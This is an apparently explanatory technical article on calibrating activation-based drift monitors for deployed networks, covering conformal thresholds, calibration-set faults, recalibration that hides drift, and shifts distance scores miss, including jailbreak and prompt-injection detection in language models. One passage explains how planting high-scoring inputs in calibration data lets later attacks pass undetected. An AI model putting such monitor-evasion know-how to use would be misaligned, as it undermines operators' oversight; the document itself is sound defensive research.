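*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that also covers dependent inputs. The bound depends on how much the joint distribution of the data changes when a calibration input and the new input are swapped. For independent inputs, this bound on the excess can be nearly twice *d*, so the simple bound is more useful.

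Barber and colleagues also show that it's better to measure the distance between scores than between inputs. If the bot's software starts adding a date to every prompt, no new prompt matches an old one, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound is useless. But the scores may hardly change if the monitor's summary of each layer isn't sensitive to the date.

Operators usually don't know *d*. Estimating it takes a representative sample of ordinary inputs from deployment, and an operator who had one would calibrate on it instead. Recent traffic is easy to collect, but it contains an unknown share of OOD inputs, so its distance from the calibration set reflects both harmless differences and the shift the monitor is supposed to detect. The bound is still useful when the gap is known, such as when the calibration set leaves out a group that makes up a known share of traffic.

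### Wrong proportions

A calibration set can include every group and still have them in the wrong proportions. The support bot that flagged 3% of ordinary English prompts and 23% of Spanish ones had an overall rate of 5% because only 10% of its prompts were in Spanish. If that share grows to 30%, the rate becomes

0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 23% = 9%

If the Spanish-speaking users leave, the overall false alarm rate drops to 3%, and the monitor detects fewer OOD inputs than it could at 5%. The false alarm rate within each language stays the same in either case.

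Operators can also create this problem by collecting equal numbers of prompts in each language, which seems fair. The high-scoring Spanish prompts then raise the threshold too far, and the monitor flags fewer inputs in both languages.

### Old data

Ordinary inputs change over time, and a fixed threshold may flag close to its target rate after one kind of change but far more after another. Yun and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of unaltered photographs, then applied it to altered ones. It flagged 5.2% of photographs with changed brightness, 4.7% with changed contrast and 6.5% with blur, but 35.0% with added noise and 78.8% with coarse pixels.

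Stricter thresholds exceeded their target alarm rates by a larger factor. In a separate test with strong random noise, Yun and colleagues kept only the photographs whose predicted class stayed the same. A 5% threshold flagged 17.5% of them, 3.5 times its target, and a 1% threshold flagged 12.4%, about 12 times its target.

One remedy for gradual change is to give recent calibration inputs more weight. In the version by Barber and colleagues, each calibration input has a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, and the p-value becomes

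*p* = (1 + the total weight of inputs that score at least as high) / (1 + the total weight of all inputs)

A common choice is to multiply an input's weight by a constant such as 0.99 for each step back in time, which halves the weight about every 69 inputs. The false alarm rate then exceeds its target by at most a weighted average of the changes caused by swapping each calibration input with the new one. Old inputs that differ greatly from current ones add little to this bound if their weights are small.

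The operator must fix the weights in advance, without looking at the data. The original guarantee then still holds if nothing has drifted. But faster forgetting leaves less data, which raises the smallest possible p-value. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the total weight can't exceed 99, so the p-value can't fall below 1/100. With a factor of 0.95, the total can't exceed 19 and the p-value can't fall below 1/20, which makes a 1% target impossible.

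Barber and colleagues tested their method on records of electricity use in Australia, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The standard method's coverage fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it.

Changing the network can also alter the activations, even when the inputs stay the same. The operator then has to recompute the statistics and the threshold, but can do so by running the stored calibration inputs through the new network.

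### Outliers in the threshold data

Operators often collect calibration inputs from live traffic, which may already contain some OOD inputs, or outliers. Bashari and colleagues worked out what this does to false alarms. Let *n*₀ be the number of ordinary inputs in the threshold set, *n*₁ the number of outliers, and *F* the average share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold. Their lemma states that

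false alarm rate ≤ *α* − (*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + 1)) × (1 − *α* − *F*)

Now suppose that 10 of 199 threshold inputs are outliers and that two of the ten score below the threshold. With a 5% target, the limit is

0.05 − (10 / 190) × (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.0105

or about 1%.

Counting ranks gives the same answer. A new ordinary input causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top 10 when combined with the 199 threshold inputs. Outliers occupy eight of those places, which leaves at most two for the 189 ordinary threshold inputs and the new one. These 190 inputs are all equally likely to take the remaining places, so the probability that the new one causes a false alarm is at most 2/190, or about 1%.

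Contamination of the calibration set with outliers usually makes a monitor raise too few alarms, because a good drift score gives outliers high scores, which push the alarm threshold up. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination reduced the false alarm rate from its 5% target to about 0.9%.

The monitor raises few false alarms but also detects fewer real shifts, just as it would if the operator had raised the threshold on purpose. The operator may not notice the missed shifts, since a monitor that seldom raises an alarm appears to work well.

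If outliers tend to score lower than ordinary inputs, so that *F* is greater than 1 − *α*, the false alarm rate rises instead, but only slightly. If all ten outliers score below the threshold, *F* is 1 and the limit is 10/190, or 5.3%. Low-scoring outliers would have to make up half of the threshold set to double the false alarm rate.

The lemma doesn't limit how much contamination can weaken detection, and the damage can be severe if someone contaminates the set deliberately. An attacker who plants ten inputs that score higher than all 189 ordinary ones controls the threshold, because the threshold is the 190th smallest score, which is now the lowest of the planted ones. Any later attack that scores no higher than that will go undetected.

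### Why deleting the highest scores backfires

Deleting the highest-scoring inputs from the calibration set can remove outliers, but it also removes some ordinary inputs that score high. The set then looks more uniform than real traffic.

For example, suppose all 199 threshold inputs are ordinary and the operator deletes the ten highest scores as a precaution. Under the rank rule, the threshold is now the 181st smallest of the remaining 189 scores. A new ordinary input exceeds it with probability 19/200, or 9.5%, almost twice the target. People cause the same error when they remove prompts by hand from a calibration set because they contain slang, typos or odd formatting that real users will keep sending.

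Label-Trim, the method that Bashari and colleagues propose, has a person check the suspicious inputs before anything is deleted:

1. Choose how many inputs the person can label.
2. Label that many, starting from the highest calibration score.
3. Remove the inputs that turn out to be outliers and keep the ordinary ones.
4. Compute the threshold from everything that remains, including the inputs nobody labeled.

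If the person labels the ten highest-scoring inputs in the contaminated set of 199 and removes the eight that are outliers, 191 inputs remain. The threshold computed from these gives a false alarm rate of about 4.7%, up from 1%, assuming that the two outliers still in the set score below it.

Labeling only the highest-scoring inputs breaks the usual exchangeability argument, so Label-Trim needs its own proof. Bashari and colleagues show that the false alarm rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n*₀ + 1) if at most *α*(*n* + 1) labels are used and the outliers that remain in the calibration set tend to score higher than ordinary inputs. With 199 calibration inputs and a 5% target, that allows ten labels and an excess of half a percentage point. Using 50 labels at a 1% target requires at least 4,999 calibration inputs.

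The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs as the ordinary inputs and six other image collections as the outliers, with features from a ResNet-18. The table shows average results for a 1% target. The last column gives the detection rate at 5% contamination as a multiple of the rate without cleaning.

| Cleaning method | False alarms at 1% contamination | At 3% | At 5% | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
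| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting the highest scores gave a false alarm rate up to 3.6 times the target, even though the number deleted matched the true number of outliers. This method detected the most only because its false alarm rate was so high.

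Bashari and colleagues also tried using the 50 labels on randomly chosen inputs and calibrating only on the ordinary ones. That monitor never raised an alarm, because a 1% target requires at least 99 inputs to set the threshold. A large calibration set with a few outliers can therefore be more useful than a small clean one.

Label-Trim can't find outliers with low scores, and it requires someone who can tell which inputs are ordinary. It also became too cautious as contamination increased. One reason is that Bashari and colleagues contaminated the data used to fit the detector at the same rate, which made the detector worse at ranking outliers near the top.

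### Outliers in the data that fit the score

Outliers in the fitting data change the score. If the separate data used to set the threshold is clean, the false alarm guarantee still holds, because it applies to any fixed score. However, the monitor detects fewer shifts, and checking for false alarms will not reveal this.

In a layer with 100 uncorrelated units, each with a standard deviation of 1, an out-of-distribution input that shifts the activations by 6 in a single direction adds 36 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. For ordinary inputs, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 14, so the shift raises it by more than 2.5 standard deviations.

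If these OOD inputs make up 5% of a large fitting set, they shift the mean toward themselves by 0.3 and raise the variance in their direction from 1 to 2.71. The same shift now adds only about 12 to the squared distance, less than one SD. Because the monitor was fitted to treat the shift as part of normal variation, changing the threshold can't restore the lost separation.

Contamination in the training data and the calibration data can also interact. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026), which studies prediction intervals, tests the two kinds of contamination separately and together. In the combined tests, the model is refitted for each level of training contamination, so the same calibration outlier can receive a different score each time. An outlier that would score near the top with a detector trained on clean data may then fall below the threshold.

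Cleaning therefore has to start with the fitting data. If fitting on a kind of outlier has given such outliers low scores, labeling the highest-scoring inputs in the threshold set is unlikely to find them.

### Duplicates and dependent samples

A calibration set of 200 prompts may hold much less information than its size suggests. In an extreme case, a logging error fills the set with 20 copies each of ten different prompts. For a target false alarm rate of 5%, the rank rule sets the threshold at the 191st smallest of the 200 scores, which belongs to the highest-scoring of the ten prompts. A new prompt has a 1-in-11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so the actual false alarm rate is 9.1%. The monitor would give a prompt that scored this high a p-value of 1/201, or 0.5%.

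Dependence is usually milder but still matters. Suppose the 200 prompts come from ten conversations with 20 prompts each. If exceeding a given threshold has a correlation of 0.5 between prompts in the same conversation, a standard survey formula gives an effective sample size of

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 19

The standard deviation of the actual false alarm rate is then about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 independent prompts. The actual rate can be higher or lower than intended, depending on which conversations the operator happened to collect.

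A random split won't expose this, because prompts from the same conversation end up on both sides. To detect it, the operator can split by conversation, using half of the conversations to set the threshold and the other half to measure the false alarm rate.

Removing duplicates isn't always right, either. If hundreds of customers each send "reset my password", the repeats reflect real traffic, and deleting them would give rare prompts too much weight. Extra copies of a single request don't show how often customers send that prompt.

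### Reused training data

The network's training inputs make a poor calibration set for the same reason that the inputs used to fit the score do. The network has often adapted to its training inputs, so ordinary new inputs look more unusual than they are.

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) shows how far alarms can rise when a monitor's reference data come from training. The study added a monitor to four detectors that classify recordings as genuine or fake. The monitor computes a recording's Mahalanobis distances from two reference groups, the genuine and the fake recordings in the detector's training data. For each group, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the training recordings' distances. The monitor alerts if a recording lies outside both thresholds, which makes it unfamiliar, or inside both, which makes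 it ambiguous.

AASIST and MHFA are two designs for the detector's final stage. ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 are benchmarks with separate training and evaluation recordings, and In-the-Wild is a more realistic collection. The table gives the share of recordings that raised an alert.

| Detector and training benchmark | Same benchmark | Other ASVspoof benchmark | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 17.9% | 23.2% | 75.5% |
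| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0% | 20.3% | 58.3% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 78.0% | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 81.1% | 95.1% | 79.5% |

The alert rate did not reliably indicate whether the data had changed. For MHFA trained on ASVspoof 2019, the rate was about the same on the detector's own benchmark as on the other benchmark. For MHFA trained on ASVspoof 5, it was slightly higher on the detector's own benchmark than on In-the-Wild.

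Some of the alerts on the "same" benchmark were justified, because the evaluation recordings include fakes from speech synthesizers that weren't in the training data. But Prokeš and colleagues found that genuine recordings had also moved away from the training reference. They think the likely cause in ASVspoof 5 is its wide variety of audio compression and recording conditions. The speakers were different too. Setting the threshold on training recordings may also have contributed to the false alarms, though the study doesn't measure this separately.

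The alerts stopped dangerous errors. When AASIST was trained and tested on ASVspoof 5, it accepted 32.3% of fakes as genuine, but only 0.02% got past both the detector and the monitor. To achieve this, the monitor sent 78% of all recordings for review. Prokeš and colleagues describe their threshold as a cautious starting point, suited to forensic work, that other users should adjust.

### Reweighting the calibration set

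If the calibration set has the right groups in the wrong proportions, the operator can correct it with weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration input by the density ratio

*w*(*x*) = how common *x* is in deployment / how common *x* is in the calibration source

For a drift monitor, both densities should describe ordinary inputs only. With these weights, the p-value of a new input *x* is

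*p* = (*w*(*x*) + the total weight of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (*w*(*x*) + the total weight of all calibration inputs)

If Spanish prompts make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of ordinary traffic, and the rest are in English, each Spanish prompt gets a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. Each English prompt gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Their prediction intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time. After they resampled the test data to favor certain conditions, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting by the exact ratio raised it to 90.8%. The results also varied more from trial to trial, because a few heavily weighted inputs dominate the calculation. They estimate the effective sample size as

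(the sum of the weights)² / (the sum of the squared weights)

For 180 English and 20 Spanish prompts, this gives about 138 instead of 200.

The method has strict conditions:

- The calibration set must come from a source that produces every kind of ordinary input found in deployment. If it contains no mobile prompts, there is nothing to give more weight to.
- The operator must know the density ratio or estimate it accurately. An operator can estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, but this is hard with thousands of activations. Araz and Spannowsky instead estimated it from the drift score alone, which is a single number.
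- The deployment distribution must not depend on the particular calibration sample, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. This fails if users reword their prompts in response to the monitor's alarms, because the calibration sample determined the threshold.

Fixed weights based on age reduce the effect of drift without removing it, but they need no estimate of the ratio. According to Barber and colleagues, they also keep the exact guarantee if the data are exchangeable, while badly estimated ratios can break it.

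Weighted p-values also make it harder to control false discoveries in a batch, because the proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is valid doesn't cover them. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023), by Jin and Candès, develops a selection method for this case. Araz and Spannowsky point to an older correction that works under any dependence between the p-values but is conservative. For a batch of 1,000 inputs, it divides the permitted false discovery rate by about 7.5, so a 10% limit becomes 1.3%.

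### Separate thresholds for each group

Giving each group its own threshold corrects for wrong group proportions in the calibration set without estimating the correct ones. If the false alarm rate is 5% for English and 5% for Spanish, it's 5% for any mixture of the two. Reweighting corrects only the overall false alarm rate, and it can leave one group with a much higher rate than the other.

The operator must define the groups before looking at the alarms. Araz and Spannowsky warn that drawing group boundaries around an apparent anomaly voids the guarantee. Each group also needs enough calibration inputs of its own.

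A new group of inputs has no threshold of its own. If a bot calibrated on English and Spanish starts receiving French prompts, applying the English threshold to them may raise too many alarms or miss a real problem. It's safer to report the French prompts separately as an uncalibrated group until someone has collected a sample to set their threshold.

### How recalibration can hide the drift

The simplest response to old calibration data is to recalibrate on a schedule. Yun and colleagues found that new thresholds, set on photographs with the same alteration as the test photographs, brought all five false alarm rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. They knew that every photograph in their recalibration set was ordinary, but an operator who recalibrates on recent traffic doesn't know that about the traffic. If it already contains drift, the new thresholds may miss the drift that the monitor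 was meant to report.

Suppose a new topic makes up 10% of a bot's traffic, and every prompt about it scores higher than any ordinary prompt. The old threshold flags all the prompts about the new topic. If the operator recalibrates on unfiltered traffic with a target flag rate of 5%, the new threshold flags only the highest-scoring 5% of all prompts, so half of the prompts about the new topic now pass.

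Frequent recalibration can hide slow drift completely. If the scores follow a normal distribution whose mean rises by 0.1 SDs each month, a monitor with a fixed threshold that initially flags 5% of inputs will flag 33% after a year. If the operator recalibrates every month, the monitor never flags more than about 6%, so no single month looks alarming.

Reweighting has the same circularity if the operator estimates the density ratio from all recent traffic. With a perfect estimate, the monitor would flag at most 5% of recent traffic on average, whatever that traffic contained. Araz and Spannowsky measured a partial version of this effect. Their weights lowered the false alarm rate from 8.7% to 5.0%, but they had learned the weights from data that included the signals they were looking for. When signals made up 1% of those data, weighting raised the median p-value of a signal from 0.049 to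 0.087. When signals made up 5%, it raised the median from 0.048 to 0.105. A 5% threshold therefore caught about half of the signals before weighting and fewer than half afterward.

No statistical adjustment can settle which changes are acceptable, because that depends on what the operator wants the monitor to report. But an operator can recalibrate without hiding the drift:

- Draw a random sample of recent inputs, including ones that raised no alarm, and have someone remove those outside the intended use. If 5% of traffic is OOD, about 210 labels will provide 199 ordinary inputs.
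- Keep the original calibration set and continue to score recent traffic against it. The new threshold can handle daily alarms while the old one records how far the traffic has moved in total.
- Require someone to approve any large change in the threshold and record the reason for it.

Recalibrating after a software update is safer when the inputs haven't changed, because operators can compute a new threshold by running the stored calibration inputs through the new network, without adding recent traffic.

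### Checking a calibration set before use

An operator can catch many of these faults before deploying the monitor. The most important checks use inputs from the deployment setting, since a second sample from the calibration source would have the same faults.

1. **Compare the groups.** List the languages, devices, products, prompt lengths and times of day in the deployment logs, and compare their shares with those in the calibration set. Small groups are easily lost. A group with 1% of traffic has a 14% chance of being absent from a random sample of 199, and on average it contributes only two inputs.

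2. **Test each group on fresh inputs.** Twenty ordinary inputs per group are enough to find a large error. If the monitor's true false alarm rate for a group is 5%, it will flag four or more of the 20 less than 2% of the time. If the true rate is 30%, it will do so 89% of the time.

3. **Look at all the p-values.** On fresh ordinary inputs they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many small ones suggest a missing group, old data or over-cleaning, while too few suggest contamination. The operator should check this within groups as well. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, the p-values looked right overall, but their average ranged from 0.66 in one group to 0.33 in another, when it should have been 0.5 in each.

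4. **Label the highest scores.** This is the first half of Label-Trim, and it shows whether the top of the calibration set consists of outliers or of rare but legitimate inputs.

5. **Trace where the inputs came from.** Count the separate users and conversations, look for copied records, and confirm that no threshold input helped to train the network or fit the score.

6. **Split by time and by source.** Set a threshold on the older half of the data and test it on the newer half, then do the same with different sets of users. Large differences mean that the threshold depends heavily on when or from whom the operator collected the data.

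7. **Leave out a known group.** Remove one group, recompute the statistics and the threshold, and see how often the monitor flags that group. Nobody can test for a group they haven't thought of, but repeating this for each known group gives some idea of what would happen if one were missing.

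## Shifts that activations cannot show even with a good calibration set

With a large, clean calibration set that represents every kind of ordinary input, the false alarm rate is what the operator intended, but the monitor can still miss a shift. The network may compute almost the same activations for the new inputs as for ordinary ones, or the activations may differ in a way that doesn't increase their distance from the calibration mean.

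### Features the network had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that distance scores fail for a reason that no calibration set can remove. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so it has no reason to learn features that don't help with that.
2. An input from a new class may have the same values as ordinary inputs on the features the classifier did learn.
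3. A distance in feature space compares only those values. It therefore answers the question "are these features unusual?", while the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks classified new pictures of these three classes with 95% accuracy. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and when this one was given pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Adding more cat pictures to the calibration set would only give a more precise estimate of the region where the dogs' features also fall.

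The same thing happens, less severely, in networks trained on many more classes. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet with three OOD collections: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from a larger version of ImageNet but show none of the 1,000 training classes. For each combination of network and collection, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on labeled features from both ordinary and OOD images. No real monitor has such labels, so the oracle's score on new images estimates the best that any monitor could do with those features. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate ordinary images from OOD ones.

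Larger networks reduce this error slowly. Even with the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale image data without class labels, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. Some other models improved abruptly, but their pretraining had included the larger ImageNet from which the OOD images came. Broad pretraining helps most when it happens to cover the inputs that later count as OOD.

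### Differences that the distance dilutes

The features often contain the difference, but it has little effect on the distance. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated features, each with an SD of 1, and the OOD inputs differ from ordinary ones only by a shift of 3 in one direction. The shift raises the average squared distance from 1,000 to 1,009, while the squared distances of ordinary inputs have an SD of about 45. If the features follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is only about 0.56. A detector that measured only the shifted direction would reach 0.98, and one that kept 32 directions, including the shifted one, would reach about 0.76.

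Li and colleagues measured this effect on the four ImageNet networks. They found the directions in which the ordinary and OOD features together varied most, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the distance and the oracle.

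An operator can't copy the method because choosing the directions requires OOD examples. Directions chosen for one kind of OOD input also don't transfer to others. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but significantly worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

Training the network on some OOD examples has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class, "OOD", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier put bottles and cans in the OOD class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

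Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows mathematically that when ordinary and OOD inputs have the same covariance and differ only in their means, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary inputs, and not on its direction. Unlike a classifier trained with labels, a detector that has seen only ordinary inputs cannot learn which direction matters.

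### Distant shifts, better distances and earlier layers

Activation-based detectors still often work. MaSF, for instance, detected 96.4% of OOD images on its benchmark. Networks learn more than their training requires, so an input that looks very different usually changes some of the features. Balachandran compared classifiers trained with OOD labels to the best of three detectors that used none. For a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of house numbers, their AUROCs were within 0.001 of each other, so the labels added almost nothing. The largest gap was for a text network given newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, a topic left out of its training. The classifier trained with OOD labels reached 0.882, while the best detector reached 0.595. For most of the less distant shifts, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10.

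This limits the argument's scope but doesn't refute it. Li and colleagues show that a distance score can fail, and an operator doesn't know in advance whether the next shift will resemble the house numbers or the Macintosh posts. The operator also can't safely assume that the gap widens steadily as OOD inputs become more similar to ordinary ones. Balachandran reported such a trend, then retracted it because the measure of similarity was a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

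Better distances can detect some of the shifts that dilution hides, but no distance can separate dogs from cats if their features are the same. Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the features, lowered the miss rate on most of the networks its developers tested, though it still missed many OOD images. Li and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++, but they tested the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines features with logits. On vision transformers, neither helped much, and sometimes they made detection worse.

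Describing ordinary inputs more accurately can even make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which ignores both correlations and differences in variance. Each step described the ordinary features less accurately but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. Balachandran's analysis suggests a reason. If OOD inputs differ from ordinary ones mainly in directions where ordinary inputs also vary a lot, dividing by the variance shrinks the useful difference and magnifies noise elsewhere. Even a perfect calibration set wouldn't prevent this, because it would only make the covariance matrix more accurate.

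The third reply is that earlier layers may keep information that the last hidden layer loses. The oracle used only the features that feed the output layer. Each layer computes its activations from earlier ones, so earlier activations differ for every pair of inputs that the last hidden layer separates, and may differ for other pairs too. The oracle's remaining error therefore doesn't show that the whole network lacks the information.

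The oracle was also linear, so its performance isn't a strict upper limit on detection, even from the last layer. If OOD features had the same mean as ordinary ones but ten times the spread, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while distance from the mean would separate the groups easily.

Researchers have found useful information in earlier layers, at least when they have labels. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on individual layers with a few labeled OOD examples, and the best intermediate layer generally gave higher accuracy than the last one across six datasets. That experiment tested classification under a shift, not detection of the shift. The evidence that earlier layers help with detection without labels is weaker. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that a single intermediate layer gave marginal and inconsistent gains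 at best, and Guglielmo and Masana could identify the best layer only in hindsight.

So it is still unknown how much of the oracle's error earlier layers could remove. Even if those layers contain the missing difference, a monitor without OOD examples still has to pick it out from the other variation among ordinary images.

### When apparent detection is only text length

The claim that a network learns only what separates its own classes applies less directly to a language model, which learns to predict text of every kind. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested whether distance scores work on language models when the features do contain the difference between reference and OOD text. The first four tasks compared a deployment reference with OOD text: non-toxic with toxic chatbot conversations, ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, normal with hateful tweets, and normal with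 spam text messages.

The first complication was that spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as normal ones in a development sample, so a score that responded only to length would appear to detect spam. Saghir grouped the messages by token count and drew equal numbers of normal and spam messages from each group. The table shows the effect on three scores computed with Qwen3-0.6B.

| Score | Spam AUROC, all lengths | Spam AUROC, matched lengths |
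|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 |
| Distance over nine measurements | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Input-D²H combines the spread of the token vectors within each layer with the movement of their average between layers. Saghir adapted it from a method for detecting hallucinations in generated text. Nearly all of its success disappeared once the inputs were matched for length, and its score on jailbreaks fell from 0.836 to 0.455. A monitor that detects spam only by its length provides no more information than a token count.

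Input-TV, which measures how much a prompt's distance from the reference fluctuates between layers, instead improved after matching by length, so differences in length can also hide a real signal. But matching also changed the sample by removing 70% of the spam-task messages, and the results apply only to lengths that both groups share.

### Useful features with a backward score

Saghir's main detector takes nine measurements of how a prompt's representation changes across the network, such as how sharply it changes direction between layers. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance between these measurements and those of 200 to 250 ordinary examples. For comparison, Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same nine measurements, using labeled examples from the toxicity and hate-speech tasks.

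On new, length-matched tweets, the labeled classifier had an AUROC of 0.644 and the distance score 0.444. The measurements therefore contained some information about which tweets were hateful, but in most pairs of one hateful and one ordinary tweet, the ordinary one had the higher distance score. A moderator who reviewed the most distant tweets first would do slightly worse than one who picked at random. For toxic conversations, the AUROCs were 0.656 and 0.457, although the second was too uncertain to rule out chance.

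An AUROC below 0.5 can come from a mistake in the test. Balachandran found an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents when memos counted as OOD. Memos were one of the network's training classes, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Saghir's reference data contained only examples labeled as ordinary, so this mistake doesn't explain the reversal.

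The explanation lies in what a distance measures. Let *μ* be the mean of the reference sample and *P* the matrix that weights the directions, which for a Mahalanobis distance is the inverse covariance matrix. For a group of inputs with mean *ν* and covariance matrix *C*, each input's deviation from the reference splits into two parts:

*z* − *μ* = (*z* − *ν*) + (*ν* − *μ*)

Squaring this, with *P* as the weights, gives a square for each part and a product of the two. The product averages to zero, because deviations from a group's own mean cancel out. This leaves

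average squared distance = (*ν* − *μ*)ᵀ*P*(*ν* − *μ*) + tr(*PC*)

The first term is the squared distance from the reference to the group's center. The second term, the trace of *PC*, is the group's spread around its own center. The identity holds for any distribution with finite variances.

Suppose a monitor uses nine measurements. Ordinary inputs are centered on the reference, so their squared center distance is 0. Their spread is 9 because a Mahalanobis distance gives each measurement an average squared value of 1, so their average squared distance is 9. The OOD inputs have a squared center distance of 2 and a spread of 5, so their average squared distance is 7. They look closer to the reference than ordinary inputs do, even though their center is farther away.

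The next table shows the same calculation for Saghir's held-out data. Each difference is the OOD value minus the ordinary one.

| OOD group | Difference in center term | Difference in spread | Total difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

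All four OOD groups had centers farther from the reference than the ordinary group did. Within the toxic conversation and hateful tweet groups, texts were more alike than ordinary texts were, and this outweighed the small shift of the groups' centers. Jailbreaks were also more alike, but their center had moved much farther.

To test whether the spread was responsible, Saghir moved each OOD point away from or toward its group's center until the OOD points were as spread out as the ordinary ones. Spreading out the hateful tweets raised their AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545, and spreading out the toxic conversations raised theirs from 0.457 to 0.572. Spam was more spread out than ordinary messages, so Saghir pulled its points together, which lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. A real monitor can't apply this adjustment, because it uses the labels and changes the measurements, not the text. It also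 doesn't explain why hateful tweets resemble one another.

The identity describes average squared distances, so it does not determine AUROC, which depends on how individual OOD and ordinary inputs compare. If every ordinary input had a squared distance of 9, and OOD inputs had 7 nine times out of ten and 40 otherwise, the OOD average would be higher, at 10.3, but the AUROC would be only 0.1. In a test on toxic online comments, equalizing the spread made the average squared distance higher for the toxic group, but the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488.

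### Where the reversal appeared and where it did not

The reversal also appeared in other models and with another way of choosing the measurements. Saghir repeated the four tasks on five language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. In 19 of the 20 results, the AUROC was on the same side of 0.5 as for the original model, and in the other it was exactly 0.5. All four directions also stayed the same when the measurements were chosen without labels from the task under test.

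Saghir then settled on a final method before testing it on new data. The toxic comments gave an AUROC of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.448 to 0.487. Ironic tweets, tested against non-ironic ones, gave 0.435, while a classifier trained with labels reached 0.614 on the same measurements. A nearest-neighbor score also tended to rank ironic tweets as less unusual than non-ironic ones, with an AUROC of 0.415, so the problem wasn't specific to the Mahalanobis distance.

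The ranking was not reversed on other tasks. Jailbreaks and spam had AUROCs above 0.5 in both the development and the held-out data, though the held-out jailbreak result was inconclusive, with only 18 examples per group. Among ten further datasets, five had AUROCs clearly above chance, including 0.711 for prompt injections and 0.792 for a change of subject in encyclopedia entries. The other five were inconclusive, and none showed a clear reversal.

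Changing the representation changed which shifts were hard to detect. A nearest-neighbor score on the average of the last layer's token vectors reached 0.891 on spam, compared with 0.742 for the nine measurements. On toxic conversations it fell to 0.302, a much stronger reversal than the original 0.457. These results show that an operator can't assume a score works just because its features are informative. The experiments cover only small models and mostly use nine hand-designed measurements, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs in larger models.

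### Why no score is best against every shift

If toxic text tends to lie too close to the reference, the monitor could flag unusually small distances as well as large ones. Saghir tried this by estimating how common each distance was among ordinary inputs and treating uncommon distances as suspicious. The AUROC for toxic comments rose from 0.468 to 0.502, which is chance level, but it fell from 0.748 to 0.666 for jailbreaks and from 0.831 to 0.691 for spam.

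Any such change makes the monitor more sensitive to some shifts and less sensitive to others. Suppose each ordinary input produces a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1. The table compares three tests, each of which flags 5% of ordinary inputs, on three possible shifts.

| Test | Detects a mean of +2 | Detects a mean of −2 | Detects an SD of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag values above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
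| Flag values more than 1.96 from 0 | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Flag values within 0.063 of 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

The second test, the ordinary distance score, is a reasonable compromise between detecting upward and downward shifts, but it never detects the group that clusters around the mean. All three tests have the same false alarm rate, so you can't use even a perfect calibration set to choose between them.

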